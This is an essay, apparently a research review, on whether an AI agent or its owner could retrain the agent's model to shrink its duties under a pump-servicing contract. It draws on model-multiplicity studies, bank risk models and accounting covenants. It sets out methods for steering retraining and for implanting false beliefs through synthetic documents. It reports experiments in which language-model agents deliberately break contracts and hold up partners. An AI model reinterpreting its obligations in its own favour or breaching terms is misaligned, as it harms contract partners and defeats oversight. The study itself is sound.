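Marx and colleagues measured how much models with similar error rates can disagree, using records of 5,380 people from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether someone will be arrested again. The best linear classifier was wrong about 32.7% of them. Among models whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher, the most divergent one they found reclassified 17% of the people. For 44% of the people, at least one model within that margin disagreed with the best classifier. Across eight datasets, that share ranged from 4% to 53%.

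The 17% is well below the 66% that the bound would allow. When they instead trained 1,100 models by varying the settings of a standard method, they found 7% rather than 17%, and 10% rather than 44%. A party that searches on purpose therefore has more room than ordinary retraining would suggest. A's problem has the same form as their search, except that A would minimise its net duties rather than agreement with the old model.

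The room to change a prediction by choosing a different model can also be larger for some people than for others. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, the prediction depended on the choice of model for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of Caucasians.

D'Amour and colleagues found large differences without searching for them. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The copies were about 75.9% accurate on ImageNet, a standard test, yet two copies disagreed on 16.0% of the images on average. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings, they disagreed on 50.9%. For a larger and more accurate classifier, the figures were 6.4% and 25.3%. An agreement that runs for years will probably come to cover pumps unlike any in the original test, and for those pumps A may be able to shift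 more duties to the other side than the test suggests.

More recent work confirms that models can differ in this way, but how much they disagree varies widely. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that language models trained with different seeds can score similarly overall but answer individual questions differently. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a rule that independently trained models disagree roughly as often as each is wrong, which is about half as often as the bound allows. The rule is approximate, since the image classifiers with 24% errors disagreed on only 16% of ImageNet.

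In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, replacing one grader's model with another changed 4.1% of all verdicts but 36.5% of verdicts on 47 ambiguous questions. Forecasting models can differ much more. On most datasets in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026), at almost every point some pair of near-best models disagreed by more than half of the best model's average error.

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found less disagreement. They used records of prison releases in Catalonia to build 78 models, all within 1% of the best. Two models picked at random made the same prediction for 91% of people, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70%. The models disagreed mostly about people close to the cutoff. One reason may be that the models had to meet extra requirements, such as similar error rates across groups of prisoners.

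That 91% is an average over random pairs, however. Another result in the same paper shows how much a deliberate choice can change. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models assigns, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. The table compares this rule with the average of ten single models they trained for accuracy. The last row follows from the error rates and the reoffending rate of 29%.

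| | Single model | Lowest score from any model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly predicted to reoffend, among those who didn't | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Missed, among those who did reoffend | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| Balanced accuracy (average success rate for the two groups) | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| Everyone predicted to reoffend | about 55% | about 40% |

Singh and Castillo chose the rule to protect prisoners. A firm that owed a service to every "high-risk" case could use the same rule to cut its list of those cases by more than a quarter. Plain accuracy rose from 64.6% to 71.2%, so the firm could present the shorter list as an improvement.

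Their finding about the cutoff also suggests that reference cases may not restrict A much. Parties will tend to pick examples that both find clear, and near-best models mostly agree on those. A flexible model could match every reference case and still change how it classifies some of the doubtful pumps.

Retraining may be unable to produce some of the models that would, in theory, favor the agent. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) describes how to search the near-best models for the fairest one, which is the same kind of search the agent would run, but for a better purpose. It treats a model as only a list of yes-or-no answers and warns that ordinary training may be unable to produce some of those lists.

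### Carrying old terms into a new model

A retrained model may classify pumps differently from the old one. For example, the old model might have had a class called "failing bearing", while the new one has four patterns of vibration and no class with that name. Someone then has to decide which of the four patterns count as a "failing bearing" under the contract.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a similar problem for a single agent that has to keep its goals. If the agent replaces its ontology (the set of things and states that its model contains), a goal expressed in the old one may no longer have a clear meaning. In one example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

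His method translates between the two ontologies in both directions. The first translation gives the probability that each new state corresponds to each old state, and the second goes from old states to new ones. He looks for the pair that lets each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible, both about what the agent will sense and what its actions will do.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five squares. The best translation he found matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It treated the new middle square as about half the old second and half the old third. The agent's goal survived because the new right end matched the old one.

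A cleaner's promise to sweep the third square would be harder to translate. The fourth of the five squares now clearly counts, but the middle one only half counts. The cleaner could argue that she has to sweep one square, and her employer that she has to sweep two. Learning more about the corridor wouldn't settle this, because they already agree about its layout.

The method also leaves other choices open. The search found different solutions from different starting points, and de Blanc kept the best of ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large ontologies. Even the right end of the corridor can be read another way. The corridor could be longer than the agent expected, so that the agent is one step short of the end, though de Blanc thinks this reading stretches plausibility a bit.

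The accuracy constraint doesn't remove this discretion, because it tests only what a model predicts, and two translations of "third square" can go with the same model. If his point carries over to contracts, A could retrain honestly, get a model that everyone agrees is better, and still choose the translation that leaves it less to do.

### How someone can steer retraining

A can get much of the benefit without solving its problem exactly. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) emphasises the role of developers' design choices in producing different models, and several routine choices would serve A's purpose.

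A can choose the training data. If it trains the model mostly on records of pumps that ran for years with a certain vibration, the model will tend to treat that vibration as harmless, even if every record is genuine.

The retraining agent can also choose the labels. If it stops labelling slow leaks as failures, the model will stop predicting them. A would probably test the new model against the same labels, so the new model may appear more accurate than the old one.

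Error weights determine how much a missed failure counts during training compared with a false alarm. Suppose a pump has a 22% chance of failing. A well-fitted model trained with equal weights would score it at 0.22. If each failure counts three-quarters as much, the score becomes (0.75 × 0.22) / (0.75 × 0.22 + 0.78), or about 0.17, which is below the contract's cutoff of 0.20. Engineers often have good reasons to adjust these weights, so the change might not look odd.

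A can also choose when to stop training, since training has no natural end. Developers often save several versions along the way or run the training more than once. Suppose A has 20 versions that are about equally accurate, and the lengths of their at-risk lists vary independently around 20 pumps, with a standard deviation of two. The shortest list would have about 16 pumps on average, and A could deploy the version that produced it.

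### What an owner can do to its agent

An owner usually controls all of these choices. It can also change particular things that a language model treats as true, using a method that Wang and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. The owner has a language model write many documents that take a false claim for granted, then trains the target model on them as if they were ordinary text.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses this method, with documents including news articles, textbook passages and scripts. It describes 25 models, each trained on one false fact with 10,000 documents. When someone argued with them over several turns, they held on to the false fact better than models that had learned to accept facts from a prompt. Training may therefore produce a firmer belief than an instruction.

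According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), the documents' consistency with one another and how directly they state the false fact matter most. Their realism and the apparent credibility of the people and institutions making the claim matter much less. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat.

A's owner might use this method to teach its agent that a certain vibration is harmless. The agent would then leave pumps with that vibration off the list in good faith. This is an inference, because the experiments tested whether models believed a fact, not whether the belief changed how they applied a contract term. The method is also riskier for the owner than adjusting an error weight, because someone could find the thousands of invented documents used to train the agent.

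### What an agent can do to itself

An agent can steer its own retraining only if it has some control over the process and some way to find out which changes help it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) demonstrates a limited version of both with a system called SEAL. A language model reads a passage, writes its own training data from it, and can also choose some of the training settings. After training on this data, the model answers questions about the passage without seeing it again, and its score serves as a reward for writing more useful data. On questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, this raised accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0%. The model's own training data also worked better than data written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

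The model doesn't have to predict how each piece of training data will change it, because the loop tries the data and rewards what works. In principle, the same loop could reward lighter duties and penalize lost accuracy, in which case it would be searching for a solution to A's problem. But SEAL's designers chose to reward correct answers.

The model also had only narrow control over its own retraining. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as a procedure a system uses to change itself to do better at a task. A self-edit could in principle be any computer program, but in SEAL and the 2026 system the model supplies only training data and settings, and a fixed procedure carries out the update.

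Neither system gave the model an obligation it could escape by retraining. An agent acting for itself would have to recognise that the agreement burdens it, see that a different model would reduce the burden, and get that model deployed. An owner can already use existing tools to search for such a model and select it, and normally decides what to deploy. In the pump agreement, A's owner is therefore a more likely source of a self-serving update than A itself.

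## Have people and firms changed their own models to lighten their obligations?

Firms used their own models to work out what they owed long before those models could learn. As in the pump agreement, the party with the obligation also does the measuring. A bank estimates how risky its loans are, and the estimate helps determine how much capital it must hold. A company calculates its earnings, and the result can determine whether it has broken a promise to its lender.

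### JPMorgan's new risk model

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office was over its risk limit. The office invested the bank's spare deposits and held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default on their debts. The limit applied to value-at-risk, which JPMorgan defined as the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only five days in a hundred. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes what happened next.

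Growth in the unit's value-at-risk had pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit. The unit could have lowered the figure by selling some derivatives, but senior managers instead temporarily raised the limit to $140 million while the unit finished a new model that it expected to give lower figures. When the new model came into use at the end of January, the unit's measured risk fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, although changing the model did not change the derivatives themselves.

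The traders kept buying, and the portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. By the end of the year, it had lost at least $6.2 billion. In May 2012 the bank went back to the old model, which nearly doubled the unit's reported average value-at-risk for the first quarter, from $67 million to $129 million.

Part of the fall in measured risk came from a mistake. JPMorgan's own task force, which also reported in 2013, found that staff ran the model through spreadsheets and copied figures in by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which made the market look half as volatile as it was. If a rate rose from 1.0 to 1.2, for example, the spreadsheet would give 0.2/2.2, or about 9%, instead of 0.2/1.1, or about 18%.

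This is the nearest case to A's retraining, because one party replaced its model and the same holdings no longer exceeded a fixed limit. The motive is less clear than the sequence of events suggests, because people in the unit thought the old model overstated the risk and may have wanted a more accurate model as well as a lower figure. JPMorgan had also set the limit itself, and the managers who could have enforced it allowed the new model. No outside party had signed an agreement that depended on the limit.

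### Banks that set their own capital requirements

Bank capital rules apply to thousands of loans at once, so researchers can use them to test how common this practice is, which they can't do with a single scandal.

Capital here means the money a bank raises from its shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators require banks to hold a minimum amount. Under the older rules, banks sorted their loans into broad categories, each with a flat capital charge. Basel II, an international standard that Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate the chance that each borrower would default within a year. The higher the estimate, the more capital the bank had to hold. The supervisor had to approve every model, and many banks had more than 100.

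*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines how banks used this freedom, based on loan records from the German central bank. Banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as the supervisor approved each model, so two banks could lend to the same firm in the same year when only one had moved its loan. Both banks estimated the firm's chance of default, but the estimate affected the capital requirement only at the bank that had moved its loan.

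| Same firm, same year | Loans where the estimate set the capital, compared with loans where it didn't |
|---|---|
| Estimated chance of default | 22–29% lower |
| Capital requirement implied by the estimate | 12.5–17.5% lower |
| Actual loan losses | similar or higher |
| Interest rate charged | similar or higher |

The interest rates are a second measure of what the banks believed, because a bank that thought a borrower was safer would normally charge it less. Behn and colleagues take the rates as a sign that the banks knew about risks that their reported estimates left out.

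They also calculated that the banks' capital requirement for loans under the new system would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76%, if the rules had used actual default rates.

Banks' estimates were furthest below actual defaults where the banks had most to gain. This included loans to fairly safe firms, because the formula was steepest at low risk, so a small cut in the estimate saved a lot of capital. Estimates also tended to be lower at banks short of capital. The pattern was much stronger under an advanced version of the system, which let banks estimate both the likelihood of a default and how much they would lose in one.

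However, the banks don't seem to have lowered their default estimates for existing borrowers. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate didn't change significantly. But estimates fell further short of actual default rates for loans issued in the year after the reform than for loans issued in the year before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010.

Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a stake in it. They mention that banks may have had less reason to record bad news that was a matter of judgment, such as a loan officer hearing that a firm's best manager is about to leave. Recording this would now increase the capital the bank must hold. If enough officers leave out such details, the model's estimates become too low even though nobody has changed its formula.

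This suggests that, in the pump agreement, A's original 20 pumps might be safer than the ones B installs later. B would remember a pump that A used to service and now doesn't. A new pump has no earlier classification for B to compare.

### When several banks rate the same borrower

American banks often share a large loan through a syndicate, in which each bank lends part of the money and estimates the borrower's chance of default. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that within a syndicate, banks with less capital reported lower risk. The difference was larger for loans that were big, risky or hard for outsiders to judge.

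The link with capital remained after Plosser and Santos removed each bank's constant tendency to rate high or low, a step that allowed for the possibility that some banks may be optimistic by habit. They also found that low-capital banks' estimates explained loan prices less well, which suggests that they contained less information. Their earlier working paper, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, put the difference in average default estimates across a portfolio at up to one percentage point.

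Most disagreement between banks' default estimates may have nothing to do with capital requirements. A study published by the Federal Reserve Board compared nine banks that held shares in the same loans. Their estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. If every bank had been skewing its estimates by a different amount, more of them should have been consistently above or below it. The result doesn't rule out a bias that all nine shared, because that bias would have moved the median too.

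In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues also measured how much lenders' estimates for the same loan differed. They link the disagreement to differences in credit models and private information as well as to incentives. Borrowers paid higher interest rates when lenders disagreed more at the start of a loan, even after the researchers accounted for the risk of the borrower and the loan, so an honest difference between models can still cost borrowers money.

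### What carries over from a regulator

Unlike B, a regulator hasn't bought sensors that only one bank can use, so it has no quasi-rent for the bank to take. It can also inspect a model before approving it, demand changes, and rewrite the rules for everybody. When a bank holds too little capital, the losses may fall on depositors, taxpayers and other banks, who never negotiated the terms. The banks in these studies also reduced only their own duty and didn't increase what the regulator had to pay, whereas A's new model raised B's surcharges.

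In both cases, the party that owes a duty also measures it, so it has an incentive to bias the measurement in its own favor. The German result is all the more worrying for B because the estimates were too low even though a supervisor had approved the models. B has no right to approve models under the pump agreement, and it would probably have fewer specialists to review them if it did.

These bank studies are a weaker comparison on timing, because neither follows one model through a retraining and records which old cases came out differently. Behn and colleagues mainly compare banks under different incentives, and Plosser and Santos compare banks with different amounts of capital.

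### Loan agreements that freeze the accounting rules

Company loans are closer to the pump agreement because two parties choose the terms. The lender usually asks for covenants, which are promises about the borrower's finances. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can demand changes or take more control.

Suppose a company promises to keep its debt below three times its yearly earnings. It owes $28 million and earns $10 million, so the ratio is 2.8. American companies calculate these figures under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), which change often. One update required companies to put many ordinary leases on the balance sheet. If that adds $4 million to the company's debt, the ratio rises to 3.2 and the company has broken its promise without borrowing anything more.

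*The Treatment of Accounting Changes in Covenants and Debt Contracting Efficiency* (Zhu, 2020) gives the example of ARTISTdirect, an American company that had issued warrants, which are rights to buy its shares. Accounting rules classified the warrants as a liability, which put the company in breach of some covenants at the end of 2005. Its lenders waived the breach in April 2006 and changed the loan documents so that the liability would no longer count.

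Parties can agree in advance how a change in accounting rules will affect covenant calculations. Under a frozen clause, the company keeps using the rules from the day of signing, even if that means keeping two sets of books. Under a floating clause, it adopts each new rule as it arrives. Under a mixed version, called freeze-on-request, new rules apply unless the borrower or lender asks to keep the old ones. In the example, the company would be at 2.8 under a frozen clause and 3.2 under a floating one. Under the mixed version, it could request a freeze and stay at 2.8, at least until the two sides had talked.

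### The price of flexibility

Some accounting changes are voluntary. A company may be allowed to switch from writing off its machines quickly to writing them off evenly, which raises its reported earnings in the early years. If earnings rise from $9 million to $10 million on a debt of $28 million, the ratio of debt to earnings falls from 3.1 to 2.8, which ends a breach if the loan's limit is between the two. This resembles a self-serving update, because the borrower has changed how it measures its earnings without changing anything in its factory.

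Lenders appear to charge for the possibility that a borrower will change its accounting methods to loosen its obligations. Beatty, Ramesh and Weber (2002), in *The importance of accounting changes in debt contracts*, found that interest rates were 84 basis points (0.84 percentage points) lower on loans whose covenant calculations excluded voluntary accounting changes. On a $10 million loan, that saves the borrower $84,000 a year.

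Like B, the lender can't tell at signing whether the borrower will exploit its freedom to switch methods, so it asks for compensation up front. But the 84 basis points measure a difference in price, not how many borrowers switched methods to escape a covenant. Companies that expect trouble may also be the ones that insist on this freedom, and a lender would charge them more anyway. Beatty and colleagues adjusted for this selection, but such an adjustment depends on having the right information about each borrower.

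### Protection against changes nobody chose

In *Contracting on GAAP Changes* (2017), Christensen and Nikolaev studied 16,655 credit agreements that American companies signed between 1994 and 2012. Over that period, agreements increasingly excluded changes in accounting rules from covenant calculations. This trend may not mean that lenders were learning to protect themselves against opportunistic borrowers.

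The trend has a simpler explanation, at least in part. Rule-makers chose the changes, not the borrower or the lender. Christensen and Nikolaev found that the trend coincided with signs that rule-makers were giving more priority to information relevant to investors and to agreement with international standards. A lender might reasonably decide that the newer rules suited its covenants less well. Excluding them then protects both sides from unintended changes in what the covenants require.

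Borrowers also want protection from changes in accounting rules. In 2016 AT&T signed a loan agreement with JPMorgan Chase that kept the old treatment of leases, when the new rule was already expected. *Corporate investment and changes in GAAP* examined 49 rule changes and found that they affected investment, particularly in research and development, at companies whose covenants were affected. A company that can exclude such changes doesn't have to cut its research budget because a new rule classifies something as debt.

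The two explanations can overlap, because an imposed rule may give the borrower more room for judgment. Zhu's example is goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of its separate assets. Companies used to write goodwill off gradually. Under newer rules they test whether it has lost value, and a borrower can influence the result. A lender that excludes this change may be protecting itself from both the rule-maker's decision and the borrower's potential use of it.

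Christensen and Nikolaev also found that borrowers facing more uncertainty were more likely to include rule changes, although these borrowers also showed a stronger trend towards excluding them. The first finding fits the argument for leaving terms open in the earlier discussion of the pumps.

### Who gets to ask for a freeze

The mixed clause, freeze-on-request, has become the usual compromise. In Zhu's collection of 18,923 loan contracts, the share using it rose from 7.4% in 1996 to 66.5% in 2017. Most earlier studies counted these contracts as frozen, so part of the apparent move towards excluding changes may have been a move towards deciding later whether to exclude them.

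Zhu tested whether the freeze-on-request clause reduced two kinds of mistake. The first is a covenant breach at a company whose finances haven't worsened. To find these, she looked for breaches that followed unusually good share returns or a credit rating upgrade. The second is a company in decline that doesn't breach, which she measured by the number of months between a sharp fall in the share price and the first breach. Both mistakes were less common under freeze-on-request than under the other clauses. However, its advantage in avoiding false breaches was not significant during the financial crisis or when borrower and lender wanted different things from a rule change.

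A party can gain by refusing to update its model. Zhu (2024), in *Treatment of Accounting Changes and Covenant Violation Errors*, describes a rule that made companies include the debts of certain related businesses that they had previously left off their books. The new figures gave a truer picture of what a company owed but brought it closer to breaking its covenants, so a borrower had a reason to ask for a freeze. In the pump agreement, A would do the same if it kept an outdated model because the better one put 28 pumps on the list. Zhu argues that the mixed clause limits such behaviour by requiring the two sides to renegotiate in good faith after a request.

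A change that neither side wanted can also create an opening for hold-up. Zhu gives the example of a borrower that has spent a loan on research when a new accounting rule puts it in breach. The borrower then needs a waiver, and the lender can demand a share of the research profits in return.

### Reading the same file from two sides

A party can also move a boundary in its own favour without meaning to. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave 94 pairs of students the same file from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before bargaining over a settlement, each student guessed how much a real judge who had read the same file had awarded, and a good guess earned a small bonus. If the pair failed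 to settle, the judge's figure decided the payment and both students paid legal costs.

Among students who learned their role before reading the file, those playing the motorcyclist guessed an award about $18,500 higher on average than those playing the driver, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among those who learned their role only after reading, the gap was about $7,000, and 6% of pairs failed to settle.

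Both groups had the same evidence and the same reasons to bargain hard, but only one group knew which side it was on while interpreting the evidence. A student who knows she is the driver may notice the line about the motorcyclist's speed and give it more weight than she otherwise would. She isn't lying, and guessing accurately would have protected her better.

A's engineers are like the students who learned their role first. They know A's interest when they retrain the model, and they have to make judgment calls, such as whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the pump or the sensor. Even if each decision is sincere, the doubtful ones may tend to favor A. B's staff also know their own side's interest, so their feeling that A has cheated them isn't neutral evidence either.

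The experiment involved students, one lawsuit and small sums of money. The students judged the case once and didn't build a model that would classify thousands of others. Because the experiment studied people, it also doesn't show how an AI system would read a file after learning which side it was on.

### Deliberate change, motivated error and honest revision

An outsider who saw only the final numbers in these cases could not tell why an estimate favours its owner. The owner may have deliberately chosen a favourable estimate, made a motivated error (a sincere reading biased by self-interest), or revised the estimate honestly and happened to benefit. The studies differ in how well they separate these explanations.

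Honest revision and ordinary disagreement should not depend on how much a party stands to gain, so they are a poor explanation for the German banks, whose estimates fell further short of actual defaults where they saved more capital, and for the American banks that reported less risk when they had less capital. They explain most of the differences among the Federal Reserve's nine banks much better. They also fit the accounting changes made by rule-makers rather than by the party that benefited.

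Separating a deliberate change from a motivated error is harder, because both grow with the potential gain. A loan officer who hides bad news to save capital and one who persuades himself that the news isn't so bad can enter the same number. In the experiment, the bonus for accuracy and the cost of failing to settle make deliberate distortion unlikely. In the German data, the interest rates suggest deliberate distortion, because someone at the bank was charging for risk that the reported estimates left out. But different people may have set the rates and run the models, without any of them knowing that their assessments of a borrower conflicted.

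Managers at JPMorgan knew that the unit was over its risk limit and expected the new model to fix that, so the lower risk estimate was at least part of the reason for the change. The staff who thought the old model too cautious may have been sincere, whether or not the limit had influenced their opinion. The spreadsheet error appears to have been an accident, but it produced a figure that people were hoping for, and they may have checked it less carefully than if it had doubled the estimate.

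## What have AI agents done so far when a contract left them room?

In the earlier cases, people ran the banks and companies, even where a model produced the figures. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups put language models in charge of carrying out contracts or instructions and gave them an incentive to do it badly. An agent that retrained to owe less would have to be willing to take value from a partner that had already invested. It might also have to ignore what the partner plainly meant, and eventually believe its new reading. The experiments test these steps separately.

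### Taking a quasi-rent

In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol play 1,440 hold-up games. In one version, a seller can adapt a water treatment unit to fit one aquarium's tanks. Adapting it costs the seller $8,000 and raises the unit's value to the aquarium from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants the unit, so once the seller has spent the $8,000, it does better to accept a price of $1,000 than to walk away.

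Each game was a single deal under one of five arrangements. The human figures come from a laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), which used the same values in euros.

| Arrangement | After the seller decides whether to adapt | Human pairs that invested | AI pairs that invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | The buyer names a price and the seller accepts or rejects it | 41.5% | 0 of 288 |
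| Reference price | The same, but both know that 15 is a commonly quoted price | – | 0 of 288 |
| Fixed price | The buyer has to pay 15 | 23.4% | 0 of 288 |
| Option | The buyer pays 15 or goes without | 90.9% | 288 of 288 |
| Renegotiable option | The buyer pays 15 or names its own price | 67.2% | 0 of 288 |

Under the plain option, a buyer will pay 15 for a unit worth 22 but not for one worth 10, so a seller that spends 8 on adapting secures the sale and keeps 7. Under the renegotiable option, the buyer can reject the price of 15 and offer 1 instead. The AI sellers foresaw this and never adapted. Under the fixed price, the buyers refused to sign because a seller guaranteed 15 has no reason to spend the 8.

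Game theory predicts all five AI results. The human sellers were more trusting, which Hoppe and Schmitz explained with Hart and Moore's idea that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. A human buyer who felt that 15 was the proper price might hesitate to offer 1. An AI agent may not show the same restraint, which matters if B relies on it to protect its sensors. The comparison is rough because the people and the models played under different conditions.

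No seller adapted the unit when the buyer could name its own price, so no buyer in these games had a quasi-rent to take. Yao and colleagues therefore told separate buyer agents that the seller had already adapted the unit. These buyers offered at most 1 for a unit worth 22, which would have left the seller with nearly the whole cost of adapting it.

The models may simply have been following their instructions, which told them to maximise profit. To check, Yao's team ran another 1,152 games with three of the arrangements and left that instruction out of half the games. Every seller still adapted under the plain option, and none did under the renegotiable option or without a contract. Some of the prompts still called the payoffs profit, but the results were the same for the prompts that didn't.

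A further test checked whether the models were just repeating the textbook answer that options protect investment. The option price was so low that the buyer would have bought even an unadapted unit, so adapting it would have wasted the seller's money. A seller relying only on the textbook answer would still have adapted the unit, but none of the 48 sellers did.

Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, played a related game in which the buyer made the investment. They nearly always refused to invest when the seller's program set the price, so they too saw the danger of a hold-up. When they could set the price themselves, they often chose badly, and Luna mostly lost money by offering far more than the program would have accepted. Weak models may therefore find it easier to recognise a hold-up than to carry one out.

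These games test whether an agent will take a quasi-rent and whether its partner will expect it to. The contracts depended only on a price and a decision to buy, so nobody could dispute what a term meant, and the rules listed every move. A capable agent acting for B would probably refuse to buy the sensors if it knew that A was likely to retrain in its own favour, but the experiment doesn't show whether B's agent would think of that possibility without being told.

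### Breaking a clear term

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) let models break contracts themselves, whereas Rizner and Krzus asked models for advice on breaking them. Its test, ContractSim, is an 11-week game between a caterer and a customer. The customer pays in odd weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers pizza, pasta and soup in even weeks. Ingredient prices change, stock spoils and orders arrive incomplete. There is no court, and the two sides can't talk after they agree.

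To keep bad negotiating from affecting the results, Sajja and Zimmermann wrote 180 contracts for this part of the study and had each model carry them out against programmed partners. One of the partners kept to the contract for as long as the model did. A program compared each week's payment or delivery with the terms, after allowing for any clause that excused a shortfall. A game counted as an unprovoked breach if the model broke a term before its partner did.

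Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then read the tested model's reasoning behind each breach and classified the breach as a knowing violation, a result of bad planning, or a misreading of the contract.

| Model and role | Games with an unprovoked breach | Deliberate | Bad planning | Misread terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, customer | 27.2% | 89.6% | 0% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, customer | 44.4% | 96.3% | 0% | 3.8% |
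| GPT-5.6 Sol, customer | 90.0% | 94.9% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, caterer | 41.7% | 89.3% | 9.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, caterer | 16.1% | 27.6% | 65.5% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, caterer | 28.9% | 50.0% | 31.8% | 18.2% |

As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment, which was due after the caterer had delivered everything and had nothing left to withhold. In one game, Claude Opus 5 kept its promises as the caterer until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then deliberately stopped delivering.

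The difficulty of the contracts doesn't explain the breaches. In the games with unpredictable supplies, the models broke their contracts about as often when a careful caterer had a 95% chance of fulfilling them as when the chance was 55%. A program written to comply broke its contracts in only 2.8% of games as a caterer and never broke one first as a customer.

Sajja and Zimmermann also retold the game as hotel cleaning and as AI hosting, with the sums of money multiplied by 100 and by 1,000. Averaged over both roles and all partners, Claude Opus 5's rate of unprovoked breach rose from 32% in catering to 44% in hotel cleaning and 57% in AI hosting. GPT-5.6 Sol's also rose, from 58% to 70%, while Gemini's barely changed. Either the story or the larger sums could have caused the increases.

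Sajja and Zimmermann told the models to maximise their own payoff. When they also told the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models then earned less, and as caterers they earned much less than the compliant program.

An instruction like this might not prevent a self-serving update. A model that has decided to withhold a payment can recognize that the instruction applies to it. But after A retrains, its agent would identify 12 pumps as at risk, service all 12, and conclude that it had kept the contract.

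In another part of the study, the models negotiated contracts with each other. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts, but about 15% of the agreements left at least one side worse off than no deal. Unless their instructions encouraged it, the models also tended not to specify what should happen if something went wrong. B might want to check how many gaps its own agent has left for A to fill.

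### Promises with and without a contract

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, by Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), compares informal promises with contracts that a third party or a program enforces. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over.

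In the main version, players can promise to pay for each other's future steps but later refuse. Without a contract, they failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, with rates from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. In some cases, the player had run out of chips.

On some boards, one player controls both squares next to the goal. Once that player's own route is safe, it no longer needs its partner and can refuse to pay for the partner's step onto either square. Players in this position broke about 30% of their promises at those squares, but only 21% when they had a contract that could pay them for their partner's success. This resembles a hold-up, because the partner has already spent chips on a route that is worthless unless it reaches the end.

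Wyse and colleagues let the players negotiate three kinds of contract before they moved:

- A tile contract lists the squares that each player will pay for. A program transfers the chips automatically.
- A points contract gives one player some of the other's points for reaching the goal. A program enforces this too.
- A natural-language contract is the negotiation itself, kept word for word. On each turn, a separate model, Qwen-3-235B, reads the conversation and decides whether it covers the proposed move.

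Boards where only one player needs help most resemble the pump agreement, because the other player can finish alone and so has the stronger bargaining position. On these boards, tile contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68%, while the stronger player's didn't change significantly. In about half of the tile contracts, both players took on the same number of squares. The stronger player apparently didn't see how to use its advantage to get a better route.

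Points contracts were much less equal. On 39% of the same boards, only one player stood to receive any points from the other. With GPT-4.1, the stronger player finished an average of 12.9 points ahead when each could see the other's position, and 5.1 ahead when neither could. A number is easier to bargain over than a route, and knowing how badly the other side needs the deal seems to help. A has this kind of knowledge about B, because it knows that B's sensors work only with A's system.

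Natural-language contracts unexpectedly made players less likely to succeed. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal 46% of the time with a natural-language contract, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a tile contract. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, slightly fewer than the players needed. But players with natural-language contracts made fewer extra deals to cover the rest, and when they turned one down, they cited their existing contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% under tile contracts. They seem to have thought that the agreement gave them more than it did.

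That misreading hurt the players who made it, so an agent that misreads a contract isn't necessarily acting out of self-interest.

The natural-language version is also the only one of these experiments that required case-by-case decisions about what an agreement in ordinary words covered. Wyse and colleagues gave that job to a model that had no stake in the game and stayed the same throughout. Of the 1,155 moves it approved, only three were errors. The players could argue about the terms beforehand, but neither could change how the judge read them afterwards. In the pump agreement, A decides what the terms cover and can replace the model it uses to decide.

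The players were older models than those in ContractSim, and each one played only against a copy of itself.

### Exploiting an unclear term

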